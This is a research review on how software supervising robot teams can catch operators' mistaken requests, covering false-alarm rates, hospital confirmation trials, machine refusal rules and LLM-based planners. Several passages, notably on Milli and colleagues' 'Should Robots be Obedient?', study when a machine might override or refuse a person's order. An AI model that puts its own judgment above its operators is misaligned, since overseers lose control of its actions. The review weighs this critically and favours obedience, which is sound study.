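Suppose an operator makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are wrong, and a detector catches 90% of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the right ones. The operator gets 67 alerts, 18 correct and 49 false, so only 27% are correct. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars. Because collisions are so rare, most alarms will be false even if the detector is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate.

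If each alert takes 10 seconds to read and answer, the 67 alerts take about 11 minutes, or 37 seconds per mistake caught. An operator who makes a request every 20 seconds would get an alert about every five minutes. That rate may be acceptable by itself, but robots that need help have to wait while the operator answers each alert.

These alerts are worthwhile under the asking rule. A flagged request has a 27% chance of being wrong, so with L = 100 the expected loss from ignoring the flag is 27, well above the 5 lost by asking. But if only 2 requests in 1,000 were wrong, the same detector would raise about 52 alerts per 1,000 requests, and fewer than 2 would be right. A flagged request would then have a 3.5% chance of being wrong. The expected loss from ignoring the flag would be only 3.5, so the software should obey without asking.

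Alerts that take up the operator's attention can also hurt their other work. Colcombe found that people did worse at a second task when an automated aid raised more false alarms. Grading the alerts by how likely they were to be right didn't remove this effect.

The best evidence on how well confirmation works comes from hospitals, where doctors and nurses sometimes order a drug or test for the wrong patient. A clinician picking a patient from a list can make much the same slip as an operator picking a drone. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. Requiring clinicians to confirm the patient's identity with a click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and requiring them to type in the patient's initials, gender and age reduced the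 odds by 40%. Typing these details makes clinicians think about who the patient is, while it is easy to click without looking. The typing also took 6.6 seconds per session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*.

*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) studied a confirmation box that clinicians in five emergency departments could not close for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first and were still 25% below the original rate two years later. Clinicians looked at each box for only 4.2 seconds on average, but preventing one error took nearly 1,300 boxes, or an hour and a half of physician time.

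The box appeared in every ordering session, whether or not anything looked wrong. The practical case for intent inference is that it could limit interruptions to requests that look wrong. If the detector in the example were as accurate as assumed, it would interrupt only 67 of 1,000 requests and still catch 18 of the 20 mistakes.

Better information can sometimes prevent the mistake without any interruption. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) examined orders in a children's hospital system. When the record included a photograph of the patient, the odds of a likely wrong-patient order were 40% lower. Nobody assigned the photographs at random, so other differences between patients may explain part of the gap. A drone display could similarly show the hiker's latest reported position beside the cell the operator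 is typing.

These hospital studies mostly detect errors by looking for orders that a clinician withdrew and soon entered again for another patient. Adelman and colleagues checked 223 such cases and found that 170 were real errors. The method misses errors the clinician never noticed, so the reductions apply mainly to slips that clinicians would have caught on their own within minutes. They are weak evidence that a confirmation box would correct a false belief.

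### Refusing an order

Refusal is appropriate when an order is dangerous or impossible. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should give reasons whenever it refuses, and that people should be able to override some refusals but not others. The operator should not be able to override a refusal if the order would endanger bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk, but should be able to do so in an emergency if the order would damage only the machine. For example, a rescue coordinator might reasonably sacrifice a drone to find a hiker before dark.

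Slavkovik and colleagues are less consistent about danger to the person giving the order. In their summary, that person can override the machine's refusal, but they also argue that a blind person shouldn't be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car. The difference may be whether the person understands the risk. A surgeon who chooses a dangerous operation understands it, but the blind person doesn't know that the car is coming. The paper presents an argument for these rules and doesn't test them with robots or people.

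They also describe five tests that Briggs and Scheutz proposed for deciding whether a robot should accept an order:

- Does the robot know how to do it?
- Is it physically able to?
- Can it do it right now, given its other priorities?
- Does its role oblige it to?
- Would the order break a rule?

A mistaken order to search B7 passes all five tests, which protect against harmful orders but don't check whether an order fits the operator's goal.

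A refusal also has to be based on a correct view of the world. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes a robot that hears an ambiguous order to destroy a notebook. It can see a green one and a red one, and its rules forbid destroying either. It refuses and explains why instead of asking "Do you mean the green one or the red one?", which could imply that it was willing to destroy one of them. But if the person means an object the robot can't see, the robot may refuse a legitimate order.

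Driverless cars can make the opposite mistake and accept advice they should reject. All seven companies that answered a US Senate inquiry claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Senator Markey's office says the Austin case, in which a Waymo car acted on a wrong answer about a school bus, casts doubt on this claim.

### Should a robot ever override the operator?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give a mathematical argument that a robot can do better by sometimes disobeying. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then does whatever best serves those preferences. The argument has four premises:

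1. The robot's task is to bring about what the person values.
2. The person knows what they value, and the robot doesn't.
3. The person's orders are evidence of what they value.
4. The person sometimes gives an order that isn't the best way to get it.

By the third premise, the robot can learn from all the orders so far, not just the latest one, and it chooses the action with the highest expected value. Obeying is always one of the available actions, so on average this robot does at least as well as one that always obeys. By the fourth premise, another action is sometimes better, and the robot does better by taking it. If the person never made a mistake, the best robot would always obey.

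Milli and colleagues also simulated one robot and one person, with ten possible actions that differed on ten features. As the robot saw more orders, it obeyed less often and gained more from disobeying. When the simulated person made more mistakes, the robot eventually gained more from disobeying, but it learned more slowly because the orders were poorer evidence of what the person wanted.

The proof also assumes that the robot has a correct model of what the person might value and how they make mistakes. When Milli and colleagues removed some features from the robot's model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

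Suppose searching B1 is worth 4 points. A drone in B7 would find nothing, but it could relay radio signals, which is worth 6. The operator correctly orders the drone to B7. If the software's model includes searching but not relaying, the software scores B7 at 0 and B1 at 4, so it may send the drone to B1 and earn 4 points instead of 6. More orders to B7 can't correct this, because relaying isn't in the model.

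Including irrelevant features did much less harm. At first the robot was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than the obedient robot and eventually gained as much as it would have with the correct model. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

One proposed way to detect a bad model is to have the robot obey the first ten orders while calculating, for each, what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. Almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences, so a robot with a good model should nearly always agree with the order. If the robot often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulation, a robot with this check did better than one without it when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

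The check looks for the preferences that best explain the orders, ignoring how likely those preferences were beforehand. A robot using this method would almost always accept the first order to B7, however strongly the context pointed to B1. This makes the robot safer when the model is wrong, but less able to catch a slip the first time.

The argument also compares only two responses, obeying and doing something else. A robot that can ask has less to gain from overriding the operator, since a question can catch the same mistake without relying on the model to be right. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should "err on the side of obedience". The asking rule leads to the same choice when the model is doubtful. A calculated p of 0.98 doesn't justify altering an order if the model leaves out radio relays.

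### Making mistakes easy to undo

Another approach is to obey the request and make mistakes easy to correct. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) gives the example of a task that goes wrong 5% of the time, with recovery also failing 5% of the time, so that only 0.25% of attempts end in failure. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that repairing a misunderstanding quickly can be better than trying to be completely accurate at the start.

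The calculation assumes that someone notices the error, and hospital records suggest that people often do. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) examined 21.4 million orders from one year in a large health system. Clinicians withdrew 1.8% of them within 30 minutes. They placed about 112,000 of the withdrawn orders again for the same patient with a detail changed, such as the dose, and about 11,500 for a different patient. Some withdrawals didn't correct errors, and errors that nobody noticed can't be identified from the records.

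Undoing works much better for slips than for false beliefs. Suppose the loss is 4 if the operator recalls the drones from B7 in time and 100 if they stay there. If the operator notices 80% of slips in time, the average loss from a slip is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 100 = 23.2. At p = 0.16 the expected loss from obeying is only 3.7, which is less than the loss of 5 from asking a question, so the software needn't ask. But if the operator notices only 10% of false beliefs in time, the average loss is 90.4 and the expected loss from obeying is 14.5, so the software should still ask.

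A recall button also has to work while the robots are moving. In Orlando, the pilot had no quick and safe way to pause the light show. A drone that lands or hovers safely on one command gives the operator a chance to correct a mistake.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as driving past a school bus while children are crossing or dropping a medical kit into a river. With the same costs, if the operator can undo a possible slip, the software should ask about it only when p exceeds about 0.22. But if a drone is about to drop its only medical kit and a wrong drop would cost 100, the software should ask as soon as p exceeds 0.05.

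## Has goal inference reduced mistakes in trials?

Software that infers a person's aim has reduced mistakes in several trials, but each used only one robot, and the person usually steered it by hand. There is much less evidence from operators who supervise several robots.

### Correcting the wrong breath

Some people with severe paralysis control a powered wheelchair by sipping and puffing through a straw. They use four inputs (a hard or soft sip, and a hard or soft puff) both to move the wheelchair and to change the direction it can move in. Users often give the wrong input. For example, someone who means to puff hard may puff softly because they are tired or saliva has collected in the straw.

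Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, tested software that separates the breath a person intended from the breath the straw measured. It combines three probabilities:

- how likely the person is to want each action at this point in the task
- how likely they are to choose each breath for that action, since they may misremember the controls
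- how likely each intended breath is to register as a different one

The second and third probabilities came from two tests of each participant. In one test, participants saw a picture of an action and chose the matching breath. In the other, they read a command such as "Soft Puff" and tried to produce that breath.

Suppose a hard puff changes the robot's direction and a soft puff moves it forward. The route requires a change of direction, so the software starts with a 90% chance that the person wants one. The straw then registers a soft puff. If this person's hard puffs register as soft 20% of the time and their soft puffs register correctly 95% of the time, there is a 65% chance that they meant to puff hard.

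The software intervenes only if its best guess of the intended input differs from the measured breath and its uncertainty is below a set limit. One version then blocks the input, and the other replaces it with the inferred one.

Ten people steered one simulated robot along set routes, with 12 runs each under blocking, replacement and no help. With replacement, they completed more runs, finished closer to the goal, took less time and rated their workload lower. The size of the effect is clearest for changes of direction in successful runs. People made five, the minimum possible, with either kind of help, and up to three times as many without help. Gopinath and colleagues show most of the other results as charts, without giving the averages.

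Runs took longest with blocking, even longer than with no help. Without help, participants could recover from a wrong change of direction by quickly making another, but with blocking they were stuck until they worked out the right breath. They still felt more efficient with blocking than with no help. Software that refuses an operator's order without suggesting an alternative could cause the same delay.

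The trial's main weakness is that the software already had the route, so it could work out the best next action at every step but would have treated a deliberate detour as a slip. The trial shows that software can correct slips when it already has the operator's aim, which is easier than inferring where an operator wants to send twenty drones.

### Correcting a false belief about the controls

In the Lunar Lander study, Reddy and colleagues did not tell the software which of nine landing sites a player was aiming for. The software relied on its model of players' mistaken expectations about how the craft would respond.

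Each of the 12 players made 45 attempts with this help and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. The help increased successful landings and reduced crashes. The published test statistics imply that the gains were very consistent across players, with an average improvement on each measure of about three times the standard deviation of the players' individual improvements.

The players' ratings suggest that the software changed their inputs in the way they wanted. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant.

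Some of the benefit may have come from the craft moving more slowly. Average speed fell by 30% with help, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which let them steady the craft. The study had no condition that slowed the craft without inferring the player's goal, so it can't separate the effect of lower speed from the effect of inference.

The players also shared this false belief. The software helped each player using a model trained on earlier players, and a model trained on the player's own attempts turned out the same. A designer could correct a shared error like this once for everyone, but an operator's false belief about a mission may be unique to that operator.

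### Landing a drone

An assistant for drone pilots produced the largest improvement in success. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 people tried to land one drone on one of nine platforms, in conditions that made depth hard to judge. The assistant had to infer which platform the pilot wanted from the pilot's actions and the surroundings. With its help, successful landings rose from 51.4% to 98.2%.

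The assistant also had two depth cameras, which helped with what the pilots found difficult, so comparing it with unaided flight doesn't show how much of the gain came from inferring the platform. To show that, the trial would have needed another version of the assistant that had the same cameras but was told the platform.

*From Novice to Skilled* (2023) extended this kind of help to missions with several tasks. Participants in earlier work had most disliked not knowing the assistant's goal, so the new assistant showed a green light when a task was ready to complete. Pilots understood it better, but a separate safety system intervened 119 times across the three assisted conditions, compared with once in the earlier study. These counts give reason to doubt that a 98% success rate on one task would carry over to a longer mission, but they don't show that the newer assistant was less safe,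 because the tasks were different.

### Recognising a destination is not preventing an error

The table compares Panagopoulos and colleagues' Bayesian method with Tsagkournis and colleagues' learned classifier on the same drives by four operators, each with one simulated robot. It shows the share of each method's predictions during a drive that named the right place.

| Driving task | Bayesian method | Learned classifier | Bayesian method with operators' clicks |
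|---|---|---|---|
| Change destination halfway | 85.3% | 95.6% | Not tested |
| Reach a place behind obstacles | 94.0% | 88.9% | Not tested |
| Visit three places in order | 67.7% | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Visit two of five scattered places | 65.0% | 44.9% | 95.6% |

Neither study gave the operators any help, so neither could show a fall in errors. In the third task, the robot started out facing the second place on the list while the operator was heading for the first, and both methods predicted the wrong place. Software that used those predictions to check requests would have questioned an operator who was doing the job correctly.

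Operators' clicks on the map raised accuracy sharply, but only because they told the software the aim.

In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) tested whether the Bayesian method could reduce errors. Thirteen people each drove one simulated robot through a disaster site, stopping to inspect five points. Either the person or the software could switch between manual driving and automatic navigation. At times the person also had to solve puzzles by mentally rotating objects.

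The older version of the software took over when the robot's movement differed too much from an ideal route to its goal. This caused conflicts when someone explored a side room, because the software treated the detour as bad driving. The software and the person would repeatedly take control back from each other. The new version inferred whether the person was exploring and, if so, left them in control. It also used a webcam to estimate whether the person was looking at the screen, and could take over a moving robot if they weren't.

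| Average per person | Older software | With inference and webcam |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Switches made by the software | 11.62 | 5.54 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |

The group had 16 collisions with the older software and 3 with the new version. The paper reports a p-value of 0.23 for collisions, which would mean no significant difference, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.023, so 0.23 is probably a misprint. Completion time and overall workload did not change significantly.

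This trial is the best evidence here that inferring an operator's aim can make driving safer. However, the new version added both the inference and the webcam, so either could have produced the improvement. Many of the collisions also came from the software's own interruptions, and participants who crashed with the older software mostly blamed the struggle for control. The new version seems to have helped mainly by making fewer errors about what operators intended. The trial had no condition without automatic switching, so it doesn't show whether participants would have done just as well if left alone.

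### An assistant that sorts errors from intentions

Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), a cockpit assistant from the 1990s, addressed a problem closer to checking an operator's requests. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes how CAMA monitored the pilot of a transport aircraft by comparing the pilot's actions with two models of expected behaviour. One model was based on handbooks and air traffic rules, and the other on the individual pilot's habits.

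When the pilot did something unexpected, CAMA used the mission's objectives and the flight plan to classify the action as an error or as intentional. It warned the pilot about errors and proposed corrections, but changed its own plan to match intentional actions, so the pilot didn't have to explain every detour.

The software can mistake a deliberate action for an error and give a needless warning. Treating an error as deliberate may be worse, because the software then changes its plan to fit the error and no longer has a basis for warning the operator.

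Ten German air force transport pilots each flew three simulated missions with CAMA. The missions included bad weather, crossing traffic, missile sites and a late change of destination. The pilots said CAMA improved safety, efficiency and their chances of survival. Lenz and Onken report ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, but not how many errors CAMA caught, missed or wrongly flagged. They also describe no comparison flights without CAMA. Ratings are weak evidence of fewer mistakes, because people in the straw experiment thought blocking made them more efficient when it slowed them down.

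Related assistants have also been flown outside the simulator. Onken (1999), in *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA*, reports successful flight tests of CASSY on a German research aircraft, and CAMA flew on the same aircraft in March 2000. These flights show that an assistant can run in a real cockpit, but measuring its accuracy requires a record of what the pilot meant each time it classified an action as an error or as intentional.

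### Experts with different priorities

Schneider tested whether software could estimate how operators want a task done. Seven drone crew members, who averaged 1,489 flight hours, each flew one simulated aircraft through three missions. At several points in each mission, the experimenters paused the simulation and asked the crew member to rank nine priorities, such as keeping track of the target, being ready to manoeuvre and staying in the area as long as possible.

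The software learned from 16 of the 21 missions and estimated the rankings in the other five. Scores range from 0, for identical rankings, to 1, for rankings that are as different as possible. Two random rankings average about 0.67. The software's estimates had a median score between 0.40 and 0.45, depending on the version. For comparison, swapping only the first and last items on a list gives a score of 0.40.

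The estimates were therefore better than chance but not close. The crew members also disagreed with each other. At 12 of the 19 points compared, the typical difference between two people in the same situation was significantly above 0.40. One person's rankings in one mission were especially unusual, which Schneider treats as a different perspective, not a mistake. Software built on the typical crew member's priorities would keep flagging this person's sound orders.

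The software also missed some sudden changes. When the aircraft's generator failed, the operator's priorities changed but the software's estimate of them didn't, even though the failure was in the data. When the aircraft lost its radio link, the software had no data on the state of the link. An operator would have the least time to correct the software in emergencies like these.

Knowing who the operator was and what they ranked first improved the estimates somewhat. But the study gave operators no assistance and did not measure how well they flew the missions, so it provides no evidence about errors.

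### Assistance with several drones

*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an assistant for a two-person helicopter crew in which the commander directs several reconnaissance drones while the other pilot flies. The assistant keeps a plan of the tasks the mission requires and infers what the crew is doing from their button presses, speech and gaze. If a planned task is overdue, the assistant treats it as neglected.

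It then estimates whether the crew could take on the neglected task alongside their current work. The response depends on the result:

- If they could, a message draws their attention to the task.
- If the extra work would overload them, the assistant simplifies the task, for example by offering a solution that takes one button press.
- If they can't handle the task and the risk is high, the assistant does it for them and announces this aloud.

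The assistant can take over tasks such as a forgotten landing check. Like OFMspert, it compares actions with expected tasks and is better suited to catching omitted steps than wrong destinations.

Brand and Schulte tested the assistant with trained military helicopter pilots in a simulator and analysed situations in which it prevented or corrected mistakes. Calculating an error rate also requires counting the mistakes the assistant missed and the times it interrupted a crew that needed no help.

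### The Lund search-and-rescue platform

Maben and colleagues demonstrate their search-and-rescue simulator with a single example mission, using its one drone and one ground robot. As of September 2026, they had left the Bayesian inference for future work and had not tested any assistance.

In the example, the operator spots a survivor through the ground robot's camera, checks the heat sensors for other casualties and drives closer. When debris blocks the way, the operator backs up, decides the drone would take too long, and steers around the debris.

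Maben and colleagues see the debris as a point where the drone could infer the operator's aim and offer help. But the operator had already considered using the drone and decided against it, so an offer based only on the blocked route would be an interruption. To avoid that, the software would have to infer that the operator cared more about time than about a better view.

The simulator could support a larger team because each extra robot can have its own data connection. It also uses a standard communication protocol that real drones and ground robots support. But in the example, the operator drives the ground robot by joystick for much of the mission, whereas the operator of a large team would mostly give group orders.

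### The missing experiment

None of these trials tests whether inferring an operator's aim catches mistaken orders to a large team. An experiment could test this in a simulated search with 50 drones and operators trained to direct them with group orders. Operators would naturally give some orders that don't match their aim, and the experimenters would plant others. The experimenters would also plant good orders that look wrong, to measure how often the software questions them.

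| Planted case | How to create it | How the experimenters know the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | The simulator changes B1 to B7 after the operator types it | The original entry |
| False belief | A new sighting arrives while the operator is busy | The mission instructions, and a log of which reports the operator opened |
| Bad timing | A ground team asks for the drones seconds before they finish a strip | The instructions say which job comes first |
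| Unusual but correct order | A ground team asks by radio for a drone to relay signals from B7, and the software doesn't receive the call | The radio message |

Planted mistakes alone would not be enough, because an operator who typed B1 and sees B7 on the screen may blame the computer and check more carefully from then on. Natural mistakes avoid this problem, but the experimenters then have to establish what the operator wanted. They could replay each doubtful order afterwards and ask the operator. Judges who don't know whether the software was helping could then compare the answer with the mission instructions.

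Planting many mistakes would also make the alerts look more reliable than they would be at work. If 27% of a detector's alerts are correct when 20 of 1,000 requests are wrong, about 67% would be correct when 100 are wrong, and operators would have good reason to trust the alerts more. Some sessions should therefore contain no planted mistakes.

Each operator would work with the assistance on and with it off, in varying order. A third condition should use simple checks that infer nothing, such as comparing records and asking for confirmation of large orders. Otherwise, a fall in errors might come only from people being prompted to look again.

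A trial with ten people, as in the straw experiment, would probably be too small. Suppose each operator makes 100 requests with help and 100 without it, and 2% of the requests made without help are wrong. Ten operators would make about 20 mistakes without help. If help halved that to 10, the difference could still be chance. With 40 operators, the same effect would mean 40 mistakes instead of 80, which would be much stronger evidence.

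The main measure would be the number of mismatched requests that the drones carry out. The experimenters would also need to count the correct requests that the software questioned or changed and the events that operators missed, and measure how long drones waited for attention. Running the same missions with 10 drones and with 50 would show whether questions worth asking an operator who supervises 10 take too much attention from one who supervises 50.

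## Can language models catch a mistaken spoken or written request?

A language model, the AI behind chatbots, lets an operator direct robots in ordinary sentences instead of with map clicks and menus. It can catch some mistaken requests, mainly when other information in the system contradicts what the operator said. The 2026 trials with robot teams measured how well the robots carried out requests and how much work this left for the operator, but not how many mistaken requests the software caught. The best counts of language models correcting a person come from an X-ray laboratory, where the models ran a scientific instrument rather than a robot team.

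### From a sentence to robot action

If an operator tells twenty drones, "Search B7 and come home before dark," the software has to interpret the sentence, write it as a formal task, divide the work among the drones, check the plan and carry it out. Each step can catch an operator's error or add a new one.

| Step | Operator's error it could catch | Error it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | A cell that isn't on the map, or that conflicts with an earlier message | Hearing "B7" as "D7" |
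| Formal task description | Two instructions that contradict each other | Leaving out "before dark" |
| Allocation to robots | A job that needs more battery power than the drones have | Choosing a drone without the right camera |
| Checking | A plan that the operator recognises as wrong when they see it | Approving a plan that follows the wrong rules |
| Execution | A movement that looks wrong on the map | Recording a search as finished when it isn't |

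If the operator meant B1, the order gets through every step unless something else points to B1.

### What temporal logic can guarantee

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events. It adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One rule might be that whenever a person is trapped, a robot must eventually inspect the scene and later rescue the person.

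Software can turn such rules into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each state represents what the robots have done so far, and the arrows show which tasks may come next. A plan satisfies the rules if it follows the arrows from the starting state to a state that counts as success. During the mission, the software can also track the robots' progress on the diagram and warn the operator if no route to success remains.

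*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with a language model for emergencies at a chemical plant. Experts wrote the formulas from written emergency plans. The automaton sets the order of the main tasks, for example rescuing people before fighting fires. The language model then breaks each task into steps, such as fetching water and spraying a fire, and a separate program assigns the steps to robots with the right equipment.

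The logic guarantees that a plan puts the tasks in an order the rules allow, but not that the rules express what the experts wanted. The formula Chen and colleagues published may contain a mismatch of this kind. One clause requires that, at every moment of the mission, someone is trapped or poisoned until a robot rescues them. Read literally, this means there must always be another rescue to come, even when everyone is safe. The clause may be a misprint, since the simulated mission ran successfully, but an automaton would enforce a mistaken clause as strictly as a correct one.

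An operator's mistake has the same effect. A mistaken order to search B7 becomes the rule "eventually search B7", and the plan passes the logic check because it satisfies that rule.

In one simulated mission, a single operator supervised 40 robots in five groups for 11 minutes. The robots handled 41 tasks, divided into 155 steps, without breaking any rules about order. (The supplement describes a platform of 20 robots, but its list adds up to 21.) In a comparison with other planning methods that use language models, the system completed 96% of its tasks, and the best alternative completed 76%. Chen and colleagues also tested eight real robots with three operators in a 16-by-14-metre model plant, and the robots completed all their tasks.

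The operator in the 40-robot mission used the interface 140 times, or about once every five seconds, although Chen and colleagues describe the operator's involvement as "sparse". The operator mostly used it to identify or confirm what the robots' cameras had found, and this work grows with the number of things the robots find.

They also tested the system with 18 volunteers, who planned missions with and without its help. The abstract reports a 49% fall in "physiological stress", but that figure comes from a questionnaire about workload. Stress estimated from heart rate and skin measurements fell by 11.2%.

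### Catching the model's own errors

In Chen and colleagues' system, the operator has to check what the system's logic can't. For example, the software labelled a container as a fire extinguisher, and an expert corrected the label to disinfectant, which the robots needed for a rescue. The software also classified green smoke as a useful resource, and an expert relabelled it as a toxic gas fire. When Chen and colleagues removed human verification, the average plan quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks from 97.6 to 57.4.

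In these examples, the person corrected the machine. But an operator could also use the same controls to wrongly relabel a toxic fire as a resource, and the software would then plan around the wrong label. Chen and colleagues report no test of such mistakes.

Automatic checks can take over some of this verification. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* describes two robot arms that follow written requests to take apart electric-car batteries. The software runs the same language model six times to get six plans. The model then checks the plans and picks the first that meets all the requirements. A final filter removes from the plan any part that the cameras haven't detected.

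On 600 requests, a single run produced a fully correct plan 76.1% of the time. Using six runs with both checks raised this to 82.4%, but also raised the average planning time from 5.6 to 32.7 seconds. If the six runs made errors independently, all six would be wrong for only about one request in 5,000, so there would almost always be a correct plan to choose. The actual gain was much smaller, which suggests that the runs often make the same mistake, or that the model misses errors when it checks its own plans.

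The model can also add a step that someone forgot to mention. If someone asks for a battery module to be removed but leaves out the screws that hold it in place, the model plans to remove the screws first. Unlike adding missing drones to a search, this is safe to do automatically, because the module can't be removed until the screws are out.

Seven volunteers each gave the arms two requests and approved the plans before the arms moved. All 14 plans matched what they wanted. If each plan had an 82.4% chance of being right, all 14 would be right about 7% of the time, so the volunteers may have been lucky or made simpler requests.

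Another safeguard is to use the language model only before the robots start work. In Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues' *Auto-HSI* (2026), the operator shows a hand gesture to a camera and describes what the robots should do when they see it. The model writes code for that behaviour, which the operator can test in a simulator. During the mission, the operator controls the robots with gestures alone.

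In 270 tests, the code produced the intended behaviour 91.4% of the time. New formation shapes were the hardest, and only about 69% of them came out right when the description wasn't highly detailed. The software rejects code that doesn't compile, but code that forms the wrong shape can still compile, so the operator still has to watch what the robots do.

In one demonstration, an operator paused the robots to add two gestures, one to deform the group vertically and one horizontally. The operator then noticed that both gestures did the same thing and explained the problem in words. The model fixed it by changing one line of code, and the whole exchange took 25 seconds.

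Three operators each used Auto-HSI to steer 50 simulated robots through three tasks, with and without random errors in the robots' wheel speeds. They completed all 18 trials. But they could see all the robots from above, which makes a wrong movement easy to spot. Nazzari and colleagues think real operators are highly unlikely to have that view. Controlling the robots as a group also didn't always keep the workload low. One operator needed 26 gestures for a task without wheel errors and 205 for the same task with them.

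### Interpreting ambiguous requests

People often leave out details because they expect the listener to work them out from the situation. CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), a 2024 program by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, infers what a person wants from both their words and their actions. It assumes the person has a plan for themselves and their assistant, and that the instruction describes part of it. CLIPS computes plans that would achieve each possible goal, and a language model estimates how likely the person would be to give that instruction if they had each plan in mind. CLIPS then uses Bayes' rule to combine this estimate with how well the person's actions fit the plan.

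For example, suppose a rescue coordinator has just sent a ground team north and says "check the cave by the river", but there are two caves near the river, one to the north and one to the south. Both caves are equally likely at first. The model estimates that a coordinator who meant the northern cave would use those words 60% of the time, and one who meant the southern cave would use them 30% of the time. A coordinator interested in the northern cave would send the team north 80% of the time, and one interested in the southern cave 20% of the time. The words alone give the northern cave a 67% chance, but the words and the action together give it an 89% chance.

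CLIPS can help before it has settled on one goal, by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals still possible. In simulated puzzles and household tasks with one person and one assistant, it identified goals more accurately than methods that used only words or only actions. It also did better than GPT-4V, a general-purpose AI model from 2023.

To catch a mistaken request, such a program would also need a realistic estimate of how often people say the wrong thing, like the 2% in the earlier B7 example.

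If the words and context still leave doubt, the software can ask the operator. *Uncertainty Mitigation and Intent Inference* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when a drone should ask. Given the request "Pick up the medicine and deliver it to the injured person", a language model estimates the probability that each object in view is the one the operator means. If more than one object is above a set threshold, the system looks for details that distinguish them, such as size or distance, or asks the operator.

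The system then plans routes under different assumptions about which obstacles, such as smoke or a net, the drone can pass through. It asks about an obstacle only if the answer could change the route. In the tests, each question carried a penalty of 10 points, plus 1 point for each obstacle it covered. The penalty for asking about two obstacles together is 12 points, compared with 11 for asking about one and another 11 if a follow-up question about the other is needed. Asking about one at a time gives a lower penalty on average only if the chance of needing the follow-up is below one in 11.

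In 25 simulated scenarios with one drone, this system always succeeded. A version that never asked questions succeeded 71% of the time in simple scenarios and 40% of the time in complex ones. A version that asked about every uncertainty also always succeeded, but it asked more than twice as many questions as this system.

Tests with one real drone and three spoken commands gave similar results. Two of the commands didn't specify which box held the medicine. The version that never asked questions flew to the nearest box, which was meant to be an obstacle, so it succeeded on only one command. Fang and colleagues' system succeeded on all three and asked an average of 1.3 questions per command, compared with 2.7 for the version that asked about everything.

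These questions resolve ambiguity, but a mistaken request can be unambiguous. If the person says "the black box" when the medicine is in the blue one, only one object fits the description, so the drone wouldn't ask. The system also treats every answer as true, so it wouldn't detect the person's false belief.

A separate mode of the system infers which task a person is heading for from their position and direction. In tests with one drone and one ground robot driven by a person, its best guess was right 95% of the time. Fang and colleagues plan to connect the two modes, so that the drone asks a question when the person's movements don't make the task clear.

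### Catching clear requests that are wrong

Software can catch a clear mistake only if it has information that contradicts the request. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that had plenty of such information. One scientist worked with a team of software agents for more than 50 hours across three sessions. The agents operated an X-ray instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results.

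Luthra and colleagues traced who made and who caught each corrected error. The table adds up their figures for the three sessions, excluding 36 corrections for which they couldn't identify who made the error.

| Who made the error | Corrected errors | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 (10%) | 19 (90%) |
| Agents | 335 | 53 (16%) | 282 (84%) |

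The percentages don't measure how well either side found mistakes, because the table leaves out errors that nobody noticed. If the scientist made 19 other errors that everyone missed, the agents caught about half of the scientist's errors, not 90%. Language models also did the tracing, although a human reviewer agreed with 18 of 21 sampled corrections.

Most of the scientist's errors were slips, misread information or inaccurate estimates. In one case, the scientist gave the agents the wrong data folder, and the lead agent corrected it. In another, the scientist entered a measurement setting that was off by a factor of ten.

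The agents also corrected a false belief. The scientist said the instrument hadn't collected any data yet, but the lead agent found the data files on the computer. The agent could look this up without inferring the scientist's aim.

The scientist often caught agents' errors by looking at the results. For example, the scientist asked for measurements that could be as close as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But a plot showed that the measurements were still on a 0.05-millimetre grid. An agent then found and fixed the fault in the code. The equivalent for a drone search would be to check where the drones flew, as well as which cell the software recorded.

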